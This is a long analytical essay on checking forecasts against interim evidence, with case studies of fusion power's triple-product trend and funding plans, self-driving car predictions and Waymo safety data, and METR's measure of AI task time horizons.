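A falsification rule and a Bayesian calculation can lead to different conclusions from the same result. Suppose the genome forecaster had promised to drop the forecast if the total at half time was below 5.64 doublings, two standard errors under the predicted value. This rule would reject a correct forecast about 2% of the time and detect an 18-month doubling time about 90% of the time. A total of 5.5 doublings is below the threshold, so the forecaster has to drop the forecast. An observer who began with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the forecast would now give it a 27% chance, and would probably agree with dropping it. But an observer who began with odds of 20 to 1 would still give it a chance of about 71%.

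Whether the second observer is being stubborn depends on where the 20 to 1 odds came from. If 20 out of 21 comparable forecasts had come true, it would be foolish to abandon this one over a single measurement a little over two standard errors low. But nobody seems to have such a record for exponential forecasts, and high initial odds may only reflect the forecaster's enthusiasm. The best protection is to write down the odds before the measurement and report the likelihood ratio separately. A sceptic who began at 3 to 1 against the forecast can then apply the same ratio of 8 to 1 and arrive at about 25 to 1 against.

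The forecaster can apply the rule without prior odds, and can calculate how often it will discard a sound forecast without specifying a rival hypothesis. A rival is needed to calculate how often the rule will catch a bad forecast, as was done for the 90% figure. A Bayesian calculation always needs a rival, and it can mislead if too few rivals are considered. Suppose the project had reached 8 doublings by the halfway point. The odds of the forecast against a rival with an 18-month doubling time would have risen more than a millionfold, even though the total would be 2.7 standard errors above the forecast. The correct conclusion would be that growth was faster than either hypothesis allowed, as it was in the real genome project. An observer would notice this by checking the forecast's own margin as well as the likelihood ratio.

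Both approaches need a threshold for acting, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly abandoning a sound project is four times as bad as continuing a failing one, it is better to stop only when the probability of failure exceeds 80%. In the yearly growth example, if any break counts as failure, that probability is 76% after the third poor year and 88% after the fourth. A manager who weighs the mistakes this way should stop after the fourth poor year, and one who considers them equally bad should stop after the second.

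## Fusion power: a trend that stopped and forecasts that depended on funding

The main measure of progress in fusion research grew about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, then stopped growing. Fusion is the joining of light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun, and governments have funded research into generating electricity from it since the early 1950s. Most reactor designs would heat two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it has to stay hot and dense long enough for many nuclei to fuse.

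### The triple product

The measure is the triple product, n × T × τ, where n is the plasma's density, T is its temperature and τ is its confinement time, roughly how long the plasma takes to lose its heat.

The heat in a cubic metre of plasma is proportional to nT, so the plasma loses heat at a rate proportional to nT/τ. Nuclei fuse in pairs, so fusion heats the plasma at a rate proportional to n², multiplied by a factor for how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. Between about 115 and 230 million degrees, that factor rises roughly as T². Fusion can therefore replace the lost heat when n²T² exceeds some constant times nT/τ, which simplifies to

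nTτ > constant

Scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel, measures the result more directly. A gain of 1 is called breakeven. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) collects published results for both measures and estimates that practical power would need a gain of about 20 if magnets confine the plasma, or about 100 if lasers compress the fuel.

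Their update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), gives more exact dates for the experiments. The table shows some records set by tokamaks, doughnut-shaped magnetic chambers that Soviet physicists invented.

| Date | Tokamak | Triple product (T-3 = 1) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 1 | |
| 1978 | Alcator A, US | 1,200 | 11 months |
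| 1984 | Alcator C, US | 6,000 | 2.6 years |
| November 1991 | JET, Europe | 30,500 | about 3 years |
| February 1995 | TFTR, US | 39,500 | about 9 years |

The average doubling time over the whole period was about 20 months, but growth had slowed long before it stopped. At the pace of the 1970s, the 1984 record would have been more than 20 times higher than it was, so an observer could have called a slowdown by then. No tokamak had beaten the 1995 result by August 2025. (Wurzel and Hsu's data give the date as 17 February 1995, although their text says 1996.)

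An observer with only the curve would have taken much longer to detect the second break, doing so between 2004 and 2010. The earlier formula for accumulating shocks, applied to the jumps between successive records, gives a delay of about nine years, or about 15 after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate.

Someone who kept track of the machines could have seen by 1998 that the trend had stopped, because nobody was building one designed to beat the 1995 record. The records of 1991 and 1995 came from tokamaks that governments had started building in the mid-1970s. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) and *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) describe what happened to their successors. The United States cancelled one planned tokamak in the early 1990s and another after budget cuts in 1995, and closed TFTR in 1997. The countries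 designing ITER, a much larger international tokamak, had been due to decide on construction in 1998 but postponed the decision.

ITER's projected triple product is about nine times the record, or a little over three doublings. A forecaster who extended the average trend in 1995 would have expected that level in 2000. In August 2025, Wurzel and Hsu listed 2039 as the date for ITER to reach it. They listed 2027 for SPARC, a smaller tokamak from Commonwealth Fusion Systems with a projected triple product about eight times the record.

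### What the triple product leaves out

Even if the trend had continued, it would not have given the date of a power plant. One reason is that the triple product does not determine the gain. TFTR's record shot had a gain of 0.16. JET reached 0.63 in 1997 with a triple product about 40% lower, and that is still the highest gain of any tokamak in the 2025 data. TFTR's nuclei were at about 500 million degrees, far above the range in which the simple formula holds. MagLIF, an American experiment that squeezes magnetised fuel, has a higher triple product than TFTR, but its fuel reached only about 30 million degrees. Below about 50 million, even a perfectly confined plasma radiates heat away faster than fusion can replace it.

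The triple product does not track progress in the most successful laser experiments. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to compress a pellet of fuel. In August 2017 it achieved a gain of 0.03. Four years later, with a slightly lower triple product, it achieved 0.69 because the fusion reactions had begun to spread through the surrounding fuel. Such a burn blows the pellet apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time and lowers the triple product even as the gain rises. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's triple-product series at the 2021 shot and track its gain instead. The gain passed 1 in December 2022 and reached 4.13 in April 2025.

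NIF's scientific gain doubled about every 17 months from August 2021 to April 2025. At that rate, it would reach 100 in late 2031. Measured from late 2019, it doubled every nine months, which would take it to 100 in 2028. Neither date is a forecast of a power plant, because scientific gain excludes the electricity that the lasers consume, and a plant would have to repeat the shot frequently, whereas NIF was meant to ignite one pellet at a time.

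Other measures have the same problem. According to Rowberg, the fusion power produced in tokamaks rose by a factor of nearly a trillion in 30 years, or one doubling about every nine months. The 1976 American programme plan listed 21 areas of work needed for a demonstration reactor. Four were basically physics, and the other 17 included materials, tritium handling and plant maintenance. A forecast based on the triple product assumes that all this work will be finished by the time the plasma is ready.

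### A plan with five dates

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the federal agency that then ran the fusion programme, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* in 1976. The plan is unusually useful for judging forecasts because it gave different dates for different budgets. It set out five "Logics", each leading to a demonstration reactor that could readily be developed into commercial plants.

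| Logic | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: research at an arbitrary level of funding | perhaps never | |
| II: moderate expansion | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logics II to IV cost almost the same in total, because a faster programme has fewer years of running costs, but they need different amounts of money each year. The next table compares two of them with what Congress appropriated, in millions of 1978 dollars, using Rowberg's figures and price index.

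| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1981 | 386 | 648 | 298 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 273 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 168 |

From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion, or 29% of what Logic III required. An observer could have known well before 1998 that the funding condition had failed. By 1981 the budget was less than half of Logic III's and below Logic II's. The next large tokamak, which was due to be running in 1985 under Logic III, was never built. ERAB (1986), the Energy Department's research advisory board, noted that the department's programme plan no longer explicitly included a prototype demonstration.

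The triple product kept rising for 14 years after the funding fell short, because TFTR and JET were already under construction or complete. During those years, the trend did not reflect the shortfall.

### When "the money never came" is a fair defence

Lakatos argued that scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members will not give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. He accepted such changes if they led to new predictions and some of those came true, and he called a programme that did this progressive. He called a programme degenerating if it only explained away its failures afterwards.

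The size of the budget is part of the protective belt. Blaming it for the missing reactor is fair in the case of Logic III, because ERDA specified the required funding in dollars per year 22 years before the deadline, and anyone can check that condition against public records. The plan also specified what would count as disappointing physics. It scheduled a 1979 review that would rate tokamak results as good, fair or poor. A reactor would follow in 1995 if the results were good, in 1998 if they were fair, and in 2005 if progress was slower. After two poor ratings, planners would reassess.

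Because the planned funding was not provided, the lack of a reactor isn't evidence against the forecast, but it isn't evidence for it either. ERDA's warning that Logic I might never lead to a reactor came true, but this only weakly supports the plan, because people who thought fusion was impossible also expected no reactor. To find out whether the planned funding would have produced one by 1998, we have to look at cases where funding was provided.

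Several fusion projects missed their targets even when they were funded. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024) describes physicist Lyman Spitzer's early-1950s plan for the stellarator, a rival to the tokamak. His third machine was to reach 100 million degrees within a decade and be, in effect, a prototype reactor. American funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but the machine reached only 1 million degrees because plasmas escaped from magnetic fields far faster than theory predicted. TFTR and JET were both designed to reach breakeven, a gain of 1, but their best gains were 0.28 and 0.63. Dean wrote in 2004 that NIF, a multi-billion-dollar project, aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. It passed breakeven in 2022.

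These cases suggest that Logic III would probably have missed its 1998 date even with full funding, though nobody can say by how much. They do not show that fusion forecasts are worthless, since NIF eventually succeeded.

A second doubt about the defence is that Congress may have cut the budget because progress was disappointing, in which case the missing money is partly evidence against the forecast. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, argues that the programme's major gains and losses all followed external events, and that scientific achievements were never enough to produce a large, sustained rise in support. The timing fits this, since budgets rose sharply during the 1970s energy crisis and stopped growing when it ended. Rowberg gives more weight to the programme's own timetable. Energy Department officials told Congress around 1984 that practical fusion power was 40 to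 50 years away, and he thinks the cost of funding research for that long was a major reason for the later cuts. Both accounts can be right, because the oil price explains the first shortfalls better than the later ones.

The defence that the funding never arrived also becomes weaker each time a forecaster uses it. In 1980 Congress passed a law aiming for a demonstration reactor by 2000, in what Dean calls a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but never provided the money. In 1990 a government panel recommended a target of 2025 and assumed that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but that year it was $244 million. After three such plans, forecasters also needed to estimate the chance of funding. If an observer in 1990 thought the money had a 20% chance of arriving and a funded programme had a 50% chance of meeting its date, the probability of a reactor by 2025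 through this route was 10%. People who heard only the date would have thought it much more likely.

Blaming a lack of funding protects a forecast from any test when nobody has said how much money is enough. "Fusion would take 20 years if we were serious about it" can't be falsified at any budget, because any failure can be blamed on our not being serious. A forecaster can make the claim testable by naming the yearly budget, the machines it would pay for and the results those machines should produce, as ERDA did.

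### Always 30 years away

In an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. IFP quotes a version from the 1970s in which the reactor "was always just 20 years away". If the wait never changes, the deadline moves one year later each year, and no one ever reaches it.

*Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) gives a harsher account, based on 60 years in plasma physics. The promised wait for a reactor was always as long as the research had already taken, so physicists a decade into the work expected one in another decade, and those three decades in expected one in another three. This is Lindy's law applied to a delay, and it moves the deadline two years later every year. For a time the official American target moved even faster, by 2.5 years per year. In 1980 the target was 2000, and in 1990 it was 2025. By 2000 the Energy Department had no target date.

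Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke on 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They recorded how many years away each one put fusion, separating the first demonstration plant from the first commercial one, and fitted trends. They conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", because the expected wait has changed. Their best-fitting curve for the demonstration plant gives these figures, which determine the implied dates.

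| Year | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

If a forecast is on course, the wait should shrink by a full year every year, not stay the same. In a straight-line fit to the demonstration answers, the wait shrinks by only a quarter of a year per year, so the expected date has moved back about nine months for every year that passed. That slope is not significantly different from zero, which is consistent with the joke, but the reported p-value implies that it is nearly four standard errors from the slope a fixed date requires.

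The data are rough. The study counts versions of the joke itself as forecasts, and they make up about a dozen of its 45 entries. It records one of these, a 2011 book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away, as a prediction of 50 years. Several of the recent short estimates come from fusion companies, which have reason to sound optimistic, or from reports about them. Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*.

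Still, the predicted date stayed the same for ten years in the last two rows of the table, unlike in the earlier ones. Anyone can check before 2041 whether that date is holding. If it is, the typical estimate published in 2028 should be about 13 years.

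## Self-driving cars: missed dates and the choice of what to measure

Fusion researchers agreed on their main measure of progress, but companies that build self-driving cars publish several, including miles between human interventions, paid rides, cities served and crash rates. A forecast can be right about one of these measures and wrong about another.

### Four forecasts and their dates

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, rode with California's governor in one of the company's self-driving cars to the signing of a law on road tests. According to Mountain View Voice (2012), he said people could "count on one hand" the years before they would experience the technology, implying a deadline of September 2017. He also expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade.

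In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He was counting customers' own cars, which a software update was supposed to make driverless. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Liu Xi (2026) reports in the Chinese *National Business Daily* that Musk planned to begin with 10 to 20 cars and reach 500 by the end of 2025.

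Journalists have extended trends too. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides with Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and that at that rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Situation when it fell due |
|---|---|---|
| Brin: people can experience self-driving cars | September 2017 | Waymo was driving volunteers near Phoenix with an employee at the wheel |
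| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | end of 2020 | none |
| Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin | end of 2025 | little growth since the launch |
| eWeek: a million Waymo rides a week | early 2026 | just over 400,000 |

Brin's forecast was vague enough that the Phoenix trial could count as fulfilling it. If he meant cars with nobody at the wheel, he was three years off, because Waymo opened such a service to the public in October 2020.

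The last two forecasts were easy to check early because they implied a growth rate. Going from about 15 cars to 500 in six months requires doubling every five and a half weeks, so Tesla needed about 90 cars in Austin by the end of September 2025 to stay on pace. Waymo's weekly rides had been doubling every five months, a rate that would have brought them to 500,000 in September 2025. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* says they reached that number in March 2026, six months later.

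Musk's 2019 forecast gave no growth curve to check, since the number of robotaxis would stay at zero until a software update and then jump to a million. But a company about to release a million driverless cars should already have been running a few. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that it had driven about 12 miles in autonomous mode on the state's roads in 2019. It said it also tested elsewhere and in the background on customers' cars, so the 12 miles were not a fair measure of its software. Still, such a low figure was much more likely if a driverless fleet was years away than if it was months away.

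### Miles between interventions

The distance a car drives before a human has to take over seems to be the closest measure of driving ability. In 2012, Brin said that Google's cars had driven about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, which he called "not good enough".

California later required companies testing on its roads to report interventions every year. Google's first report covered 424,000 miles up to November 2015. Test drivers took over 341 times, or about once every 1,200 miles, and Google's simulations showed that 13 of those cases would have ended in contact with something. That rate, one every 33,000 miles, is no better than Brin's figure from three years earlier. The comparison is rough because Google had since moved much of its testing from motorways to city streets.

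Human drivers did far better, with 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States, or one every 530,000 miles, according to Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. To match that by Brin's date, Google needed a 16-fold improvement in 20 months, or a doubling every five months. In January 2016, an observer with these figures had good reason to doubt the date.

However, anyone who kept using this measure would have badly misjudged Waymo's progress. Waymo's reports show about 1,200 miles per intervention in 2015 and 30,000 in 2020, a doubling every 13 months. The figure fell to about 8,000 in 2021, when Waymo greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco, and was about 10,000 in 2024, when the old trend would have put it at around 380,000. Yet in those years Waymo went from its first public driverless rides to more than 100,000 a week.

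The reports have well-known flaws. Each company decides which interventions count and where to send its test cars, so a company that moves to harder streets looks worse. The figures also leave out the driverless taxis that carry paying passengers in California, which were Waymo's main product by 2024. That year Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported about 28,000 miles per intervention, nearly three times Waymo's figure, although it had no comparable public service.

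### Why a good demonstration comes years too early

Suppose that once every 100 miles, a self-driving car makes an error that would injure someone if no human stepped in. It will complete a ten-mile demonstration without such an error about 90% of the time, which will reasonably impress the audience. Human driving results in about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or one every 1.3 million miles. The car would have to become 13,000 times more reliable to match that rate.

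Suppose each tenfold cut in errors takes two years of work. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving AI team, calls this kind of progress a "march of nines", because going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

| Years after the demonstration | Miles between dangerous errors | Chance of a clean ten-mile demonstration | Errors a day in a fleet driving 100,000 miles |
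|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 99.99% | 1 |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 1 every ten days |

The improvement is perfectly exponential, doubling every seven months, but the car needs more than eight years after the demonstration to reach the human injury rate. The public sees no apparent change in that time because the demonstration was already nearly perfect. It sees the high success rate and wrongly concludes that the goal is near, which is the reverse of the lake owner's mistake.

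Counting the car's failures would show the real rate of progress, and doing so takes the fewest miles early on. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating a failure rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 failures. In the example, that means 9,600 miles at the time of the demonstration and 96 million miles eight years later. The fleet in the table would need over two and a half years to drive 96 million miles, and if the car kept improving at the same pace, the estimate would be badly out of date by then.

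### How many miles show that a car is safe

Deaths are the hardest case, because they are so rare. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock ask how large n must be for this to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet with the same death rate would have only a one in twenty chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before release.

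Waymo has now driven about that first distance. Its safety hub publishes mileage for five metropolitan areas, which totaled 271 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo was adding nearly 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. But Kalra and Paddock were right about the order of events, because Waymo collected most of this evidence after it had launched a commercial service.

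People died in at least two crashes involving Waymo cars in 2025, both after another driver ran into the Waymo. The human rate counts deaths regardless of who is at fault, so these have to count too. With two deaths, the same method requires about 580 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the end of 2027 at its mid-2026 pace. The calculation also assumes that the cars and how people use them stay the same, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo keeps changing its software, vehicles and cities, so some of the early miles may be weak evidence about the current cars.

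Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. In an independent check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They estimated that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the underlying rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles. The researchers relied on Waymo for some of the mileage, and their judgments about police reports could be wrong in individual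 cases, but such errors are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

### Rides, miles and places

Waymo's crash rate has hardly changed as the company has grown. Understanding AI reports that Waymo had already estimated 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 96 million miles through June 2025. The average reached 82% a year later, so the figure for the newer miles must have been about 83%. The crash rate shows no exponential trend, and on the other measures the speed of growth depends on what is counted.

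| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, paid rides a week | 10,000 (May 2023) | 250,000 (April 2025) | 5 months |
| | 250,000 (April 2025) | 500,000 (March 2026) | 11 months |
| Waymo, total driverless miles | 22 million (June 2024) | 96 million (June 2025) | 6 months |
| | 96 million (June 2025) | 271 million (June 2026) | 8 months |
| Waymo, driverless miles per quarter | 31 million (July to September 2025) | 47 million (April to June 2026) | 15 months |
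| Waymo, cities | 10 (March 2026) | 14 (September 2026) | about a year |
| Tesla, miles without a monitor | 380,000 (late July 2026) | 1 million (early September 2026) | about a month |

The quarterly miles exclude Atlanta, which Waymo left out of its 2025 totals. The September 2025 total used to calculate them comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

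Waymo's growth looks best when measured by total miles to date, because that total never falls and keeps rising even if the fleet drives the same distance every month. Quarterly miles are a more accurate measure, but they still overstate the service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

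Companies also choose when to publish a figure. According to FutureSearch, Waymo's owner, Alphabet, left weekly rides out of its earnings calls in July and October 2026, and in November a spokesperson still gave the number as over half a million. The California regulator recorded 1,528,823 Waymo rides in that state alone in September, about 357,000 a week and a record, so the lack of a new company figure was not evidence that growth had stopped in March. A regulator that publishes every quarter, whether the quarter was good or bad, is a much better source for an interim test than a company that announces milestones.

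Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) gives the mileage without a monitor in the car. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* could not establish whether that total included miles with a monitor. If it excluded them, the doubling time was still about a month. If it included them, we cannot tell from the total how fast driverless operation is growing. The doubling time is short partly because Tesla started from almost nothing, as Waymo once did.

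None of these trends predicts when people will have a car that can take them anywhere, which is what most people associate with self-driving cars. Waymo could increase its rides tenfold by putting more cars on the same streets, so a forecast that turns its ride count into such a date has to assume a threshold number of rides, and nobody has proposed a convincing one. Waymo still operates in bounded zones. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Each new city takes time. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo began with invited riders in February 2026 and let everyone in only in August.

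Service area can be as misleading as ride counts. By June 2026 Tesla's service without monitors covered the whole Austin metropolitan area, which sounds closer to "anywhere" than Waymo's zones, but Liu reports that about 20 cars served it. Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, and Waymo had 577. Growth in rides also depends on money for cars, as progress in fusion depended on budgets. Waymo raised $16 billion in 2026 and had about 4,000 vehicles in November, according to the research firm Sacra.

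### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, thought in 2018 that the public expected too much too soon. On 1 January that year he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them publicly every New Year's Day since. *Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* explains that he labels each prediction "by" a year, "no earlier than" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which means after 2049.

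A forecast that something will happen no earlier than 2032 can fail on any day before then, unlike a forecast with a deadline. Such sceptical forecasts are therefore easy to test early if the sceptic writes them down. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) lists the original forecasts, four of which concern driverless taxis.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | What Waymo has done |
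|---|---|---|
| A service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours and weather | 2021 | opened near Phoenix, October 2020 |
| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | ten markets, February 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities, September 2026 |
| A service that picks up and drops off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | open to everyone in San Francisco, June 2024 |

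He was close on the first two predictions. The Phoenix service beat his date by less than three months, and only if a suburb counts as part of a major city. He was too pessimistic about the last one by about eight years. He seems to have thought that stopping wherever a passenger asks was much harder than driving between fixed points, but Waymo solved both problems at nearly the same time.

In a section of *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* on what he "nearly got wrong", Brooks (2026) argues that Waymo's cars are not truly self-driving because humans still help them occasionally. A commenter on *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a forum thread about the review, calls this "heavy handed rules lawyering" and cites California's intervention figures. Those figures count test drivers taking over, so they do not measure how often remote staff help a taxi with an empty driver's seat. But the commenter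 has the stronger argument, because most people would call a taxi driverless if nobody is driving it, and by that standard the 2032 prediction failed in 2024.

Remote help still matters because a service that needs many helpers will be expensive to expand. In 2025 Brooks added predictions for the period to 2036. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) names the human intervention rate as the key measure and says that only Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. Tesla's mileage will test the claim about Waymo and Zoox within a few years. The claim about the intervention rate can be tested only if companies publish how often their staff step in.

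Other sceptics have done worse than Brooks because they judged the whole industry by its worst news. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated". But weekly rides at Waymo, the leading company, grew fivefold from 10,000 in May 2023 to 50,000 in May 2024, and have grown at least tenfold since. Sceptics who checked Waymo's growth rate would have seen that the trend was continuing despite Cruise's failure.

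The optimists, by contrast, were right that the cars would come, and Waymo's safety record is better than many sceptics thought possible. But the optimists based their dates on a demonstration or a short run of fast growth. Brooks's prediction about 50 cities will be the next test of both sides. If the number of cities Waymo serves keeps doubling every year, it will reach 50 in the summer of 2028, only months after the earliest date he allowed.

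## Testing the trend in AI capabilities

Most arguments about the pace of AI progress refer to one chart, METR's plot of the time horizons of leading AI systems against their release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting it to suggest that AI may soon replace much human knowledge work. Self-driving companies each choose their own figures, but optimists and sceptics about AI mostly argue over the same data, which makes an interim test possible if the measure is good enough.

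### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, with results that can be checked. The tasks ranged from small programming jobs to machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR paid skilled people to do many of the tasks and timed them, then had AI systems attempt the same tasks.

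For each system, the researchers then fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, though the AI system may finish much faster. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the system has a 50% chance of success, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is one hour, the system completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

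The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against release date for the systems that led the field when they came out, and to fit a straight line. For 2019 to early 2025, the slope of this line gave the original doubling time of seven months, and the line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithms.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. METR published its latest estimate on 20 November 2026.

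| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, as first published | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 6 months | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the original task set with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

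Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the change of tasks. If the newer tasks stretch the scale as much as the earlier revision that Costa examined did, progress has become about 1.6 times as fast, rather than 1.9 times.

METR attached two warnings to the new figures. First, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people have been timed on test tasks that take weeks. Second, the 3.6-month figure covers only work that can be checked automatically. To test other work, METR's researchers asked AI systems to design new evaluations and scored the designs themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they found none of the designs useful, and that AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Systems are improving at this kind of work too, but METR has too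 few judgment tasks to say how fast. A year earlier every design was clearly below METR's bar, whereas Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached what METR called borderline above it.

### The curve that should have flattened

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) used METR's own data to argue that growth might be about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but had put the inflection point far in the future.

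They also fitted a second model, which multiplies the capability of the base model by a reasoning component. Developers train the base model to predict text, then add reasoning through further training, a step that began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. If both components follow logistic curves, the base component passed its inflection in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. They argued that scaling up base models had become too expensive, so reasoning alone had kept the trend going, and only another breakthrough of the same size could extend it.

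The paper compares the models by their mean squared error on the same 15 systems. The square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

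The logistic curve's apparent advantage comes from an in-sample comparison, meaning that the researchers judged each model on the data they had fitted it to. The comparison also favours any curve fitted in minutes, as the single logistic was, over METR's line, which minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A model that predicts five minutes for a system whose horizon is six seconds is wrong by a factor of 50 but adds only 24 to the total of squared errors, while predicting 180 minutes for a system at 160 adds 400. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the few newest systems, and only three of the 15 came out after the supposed inflection. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair, that their models have more parameters, and that they are offering a plausible alternative and not a forecast of their own.

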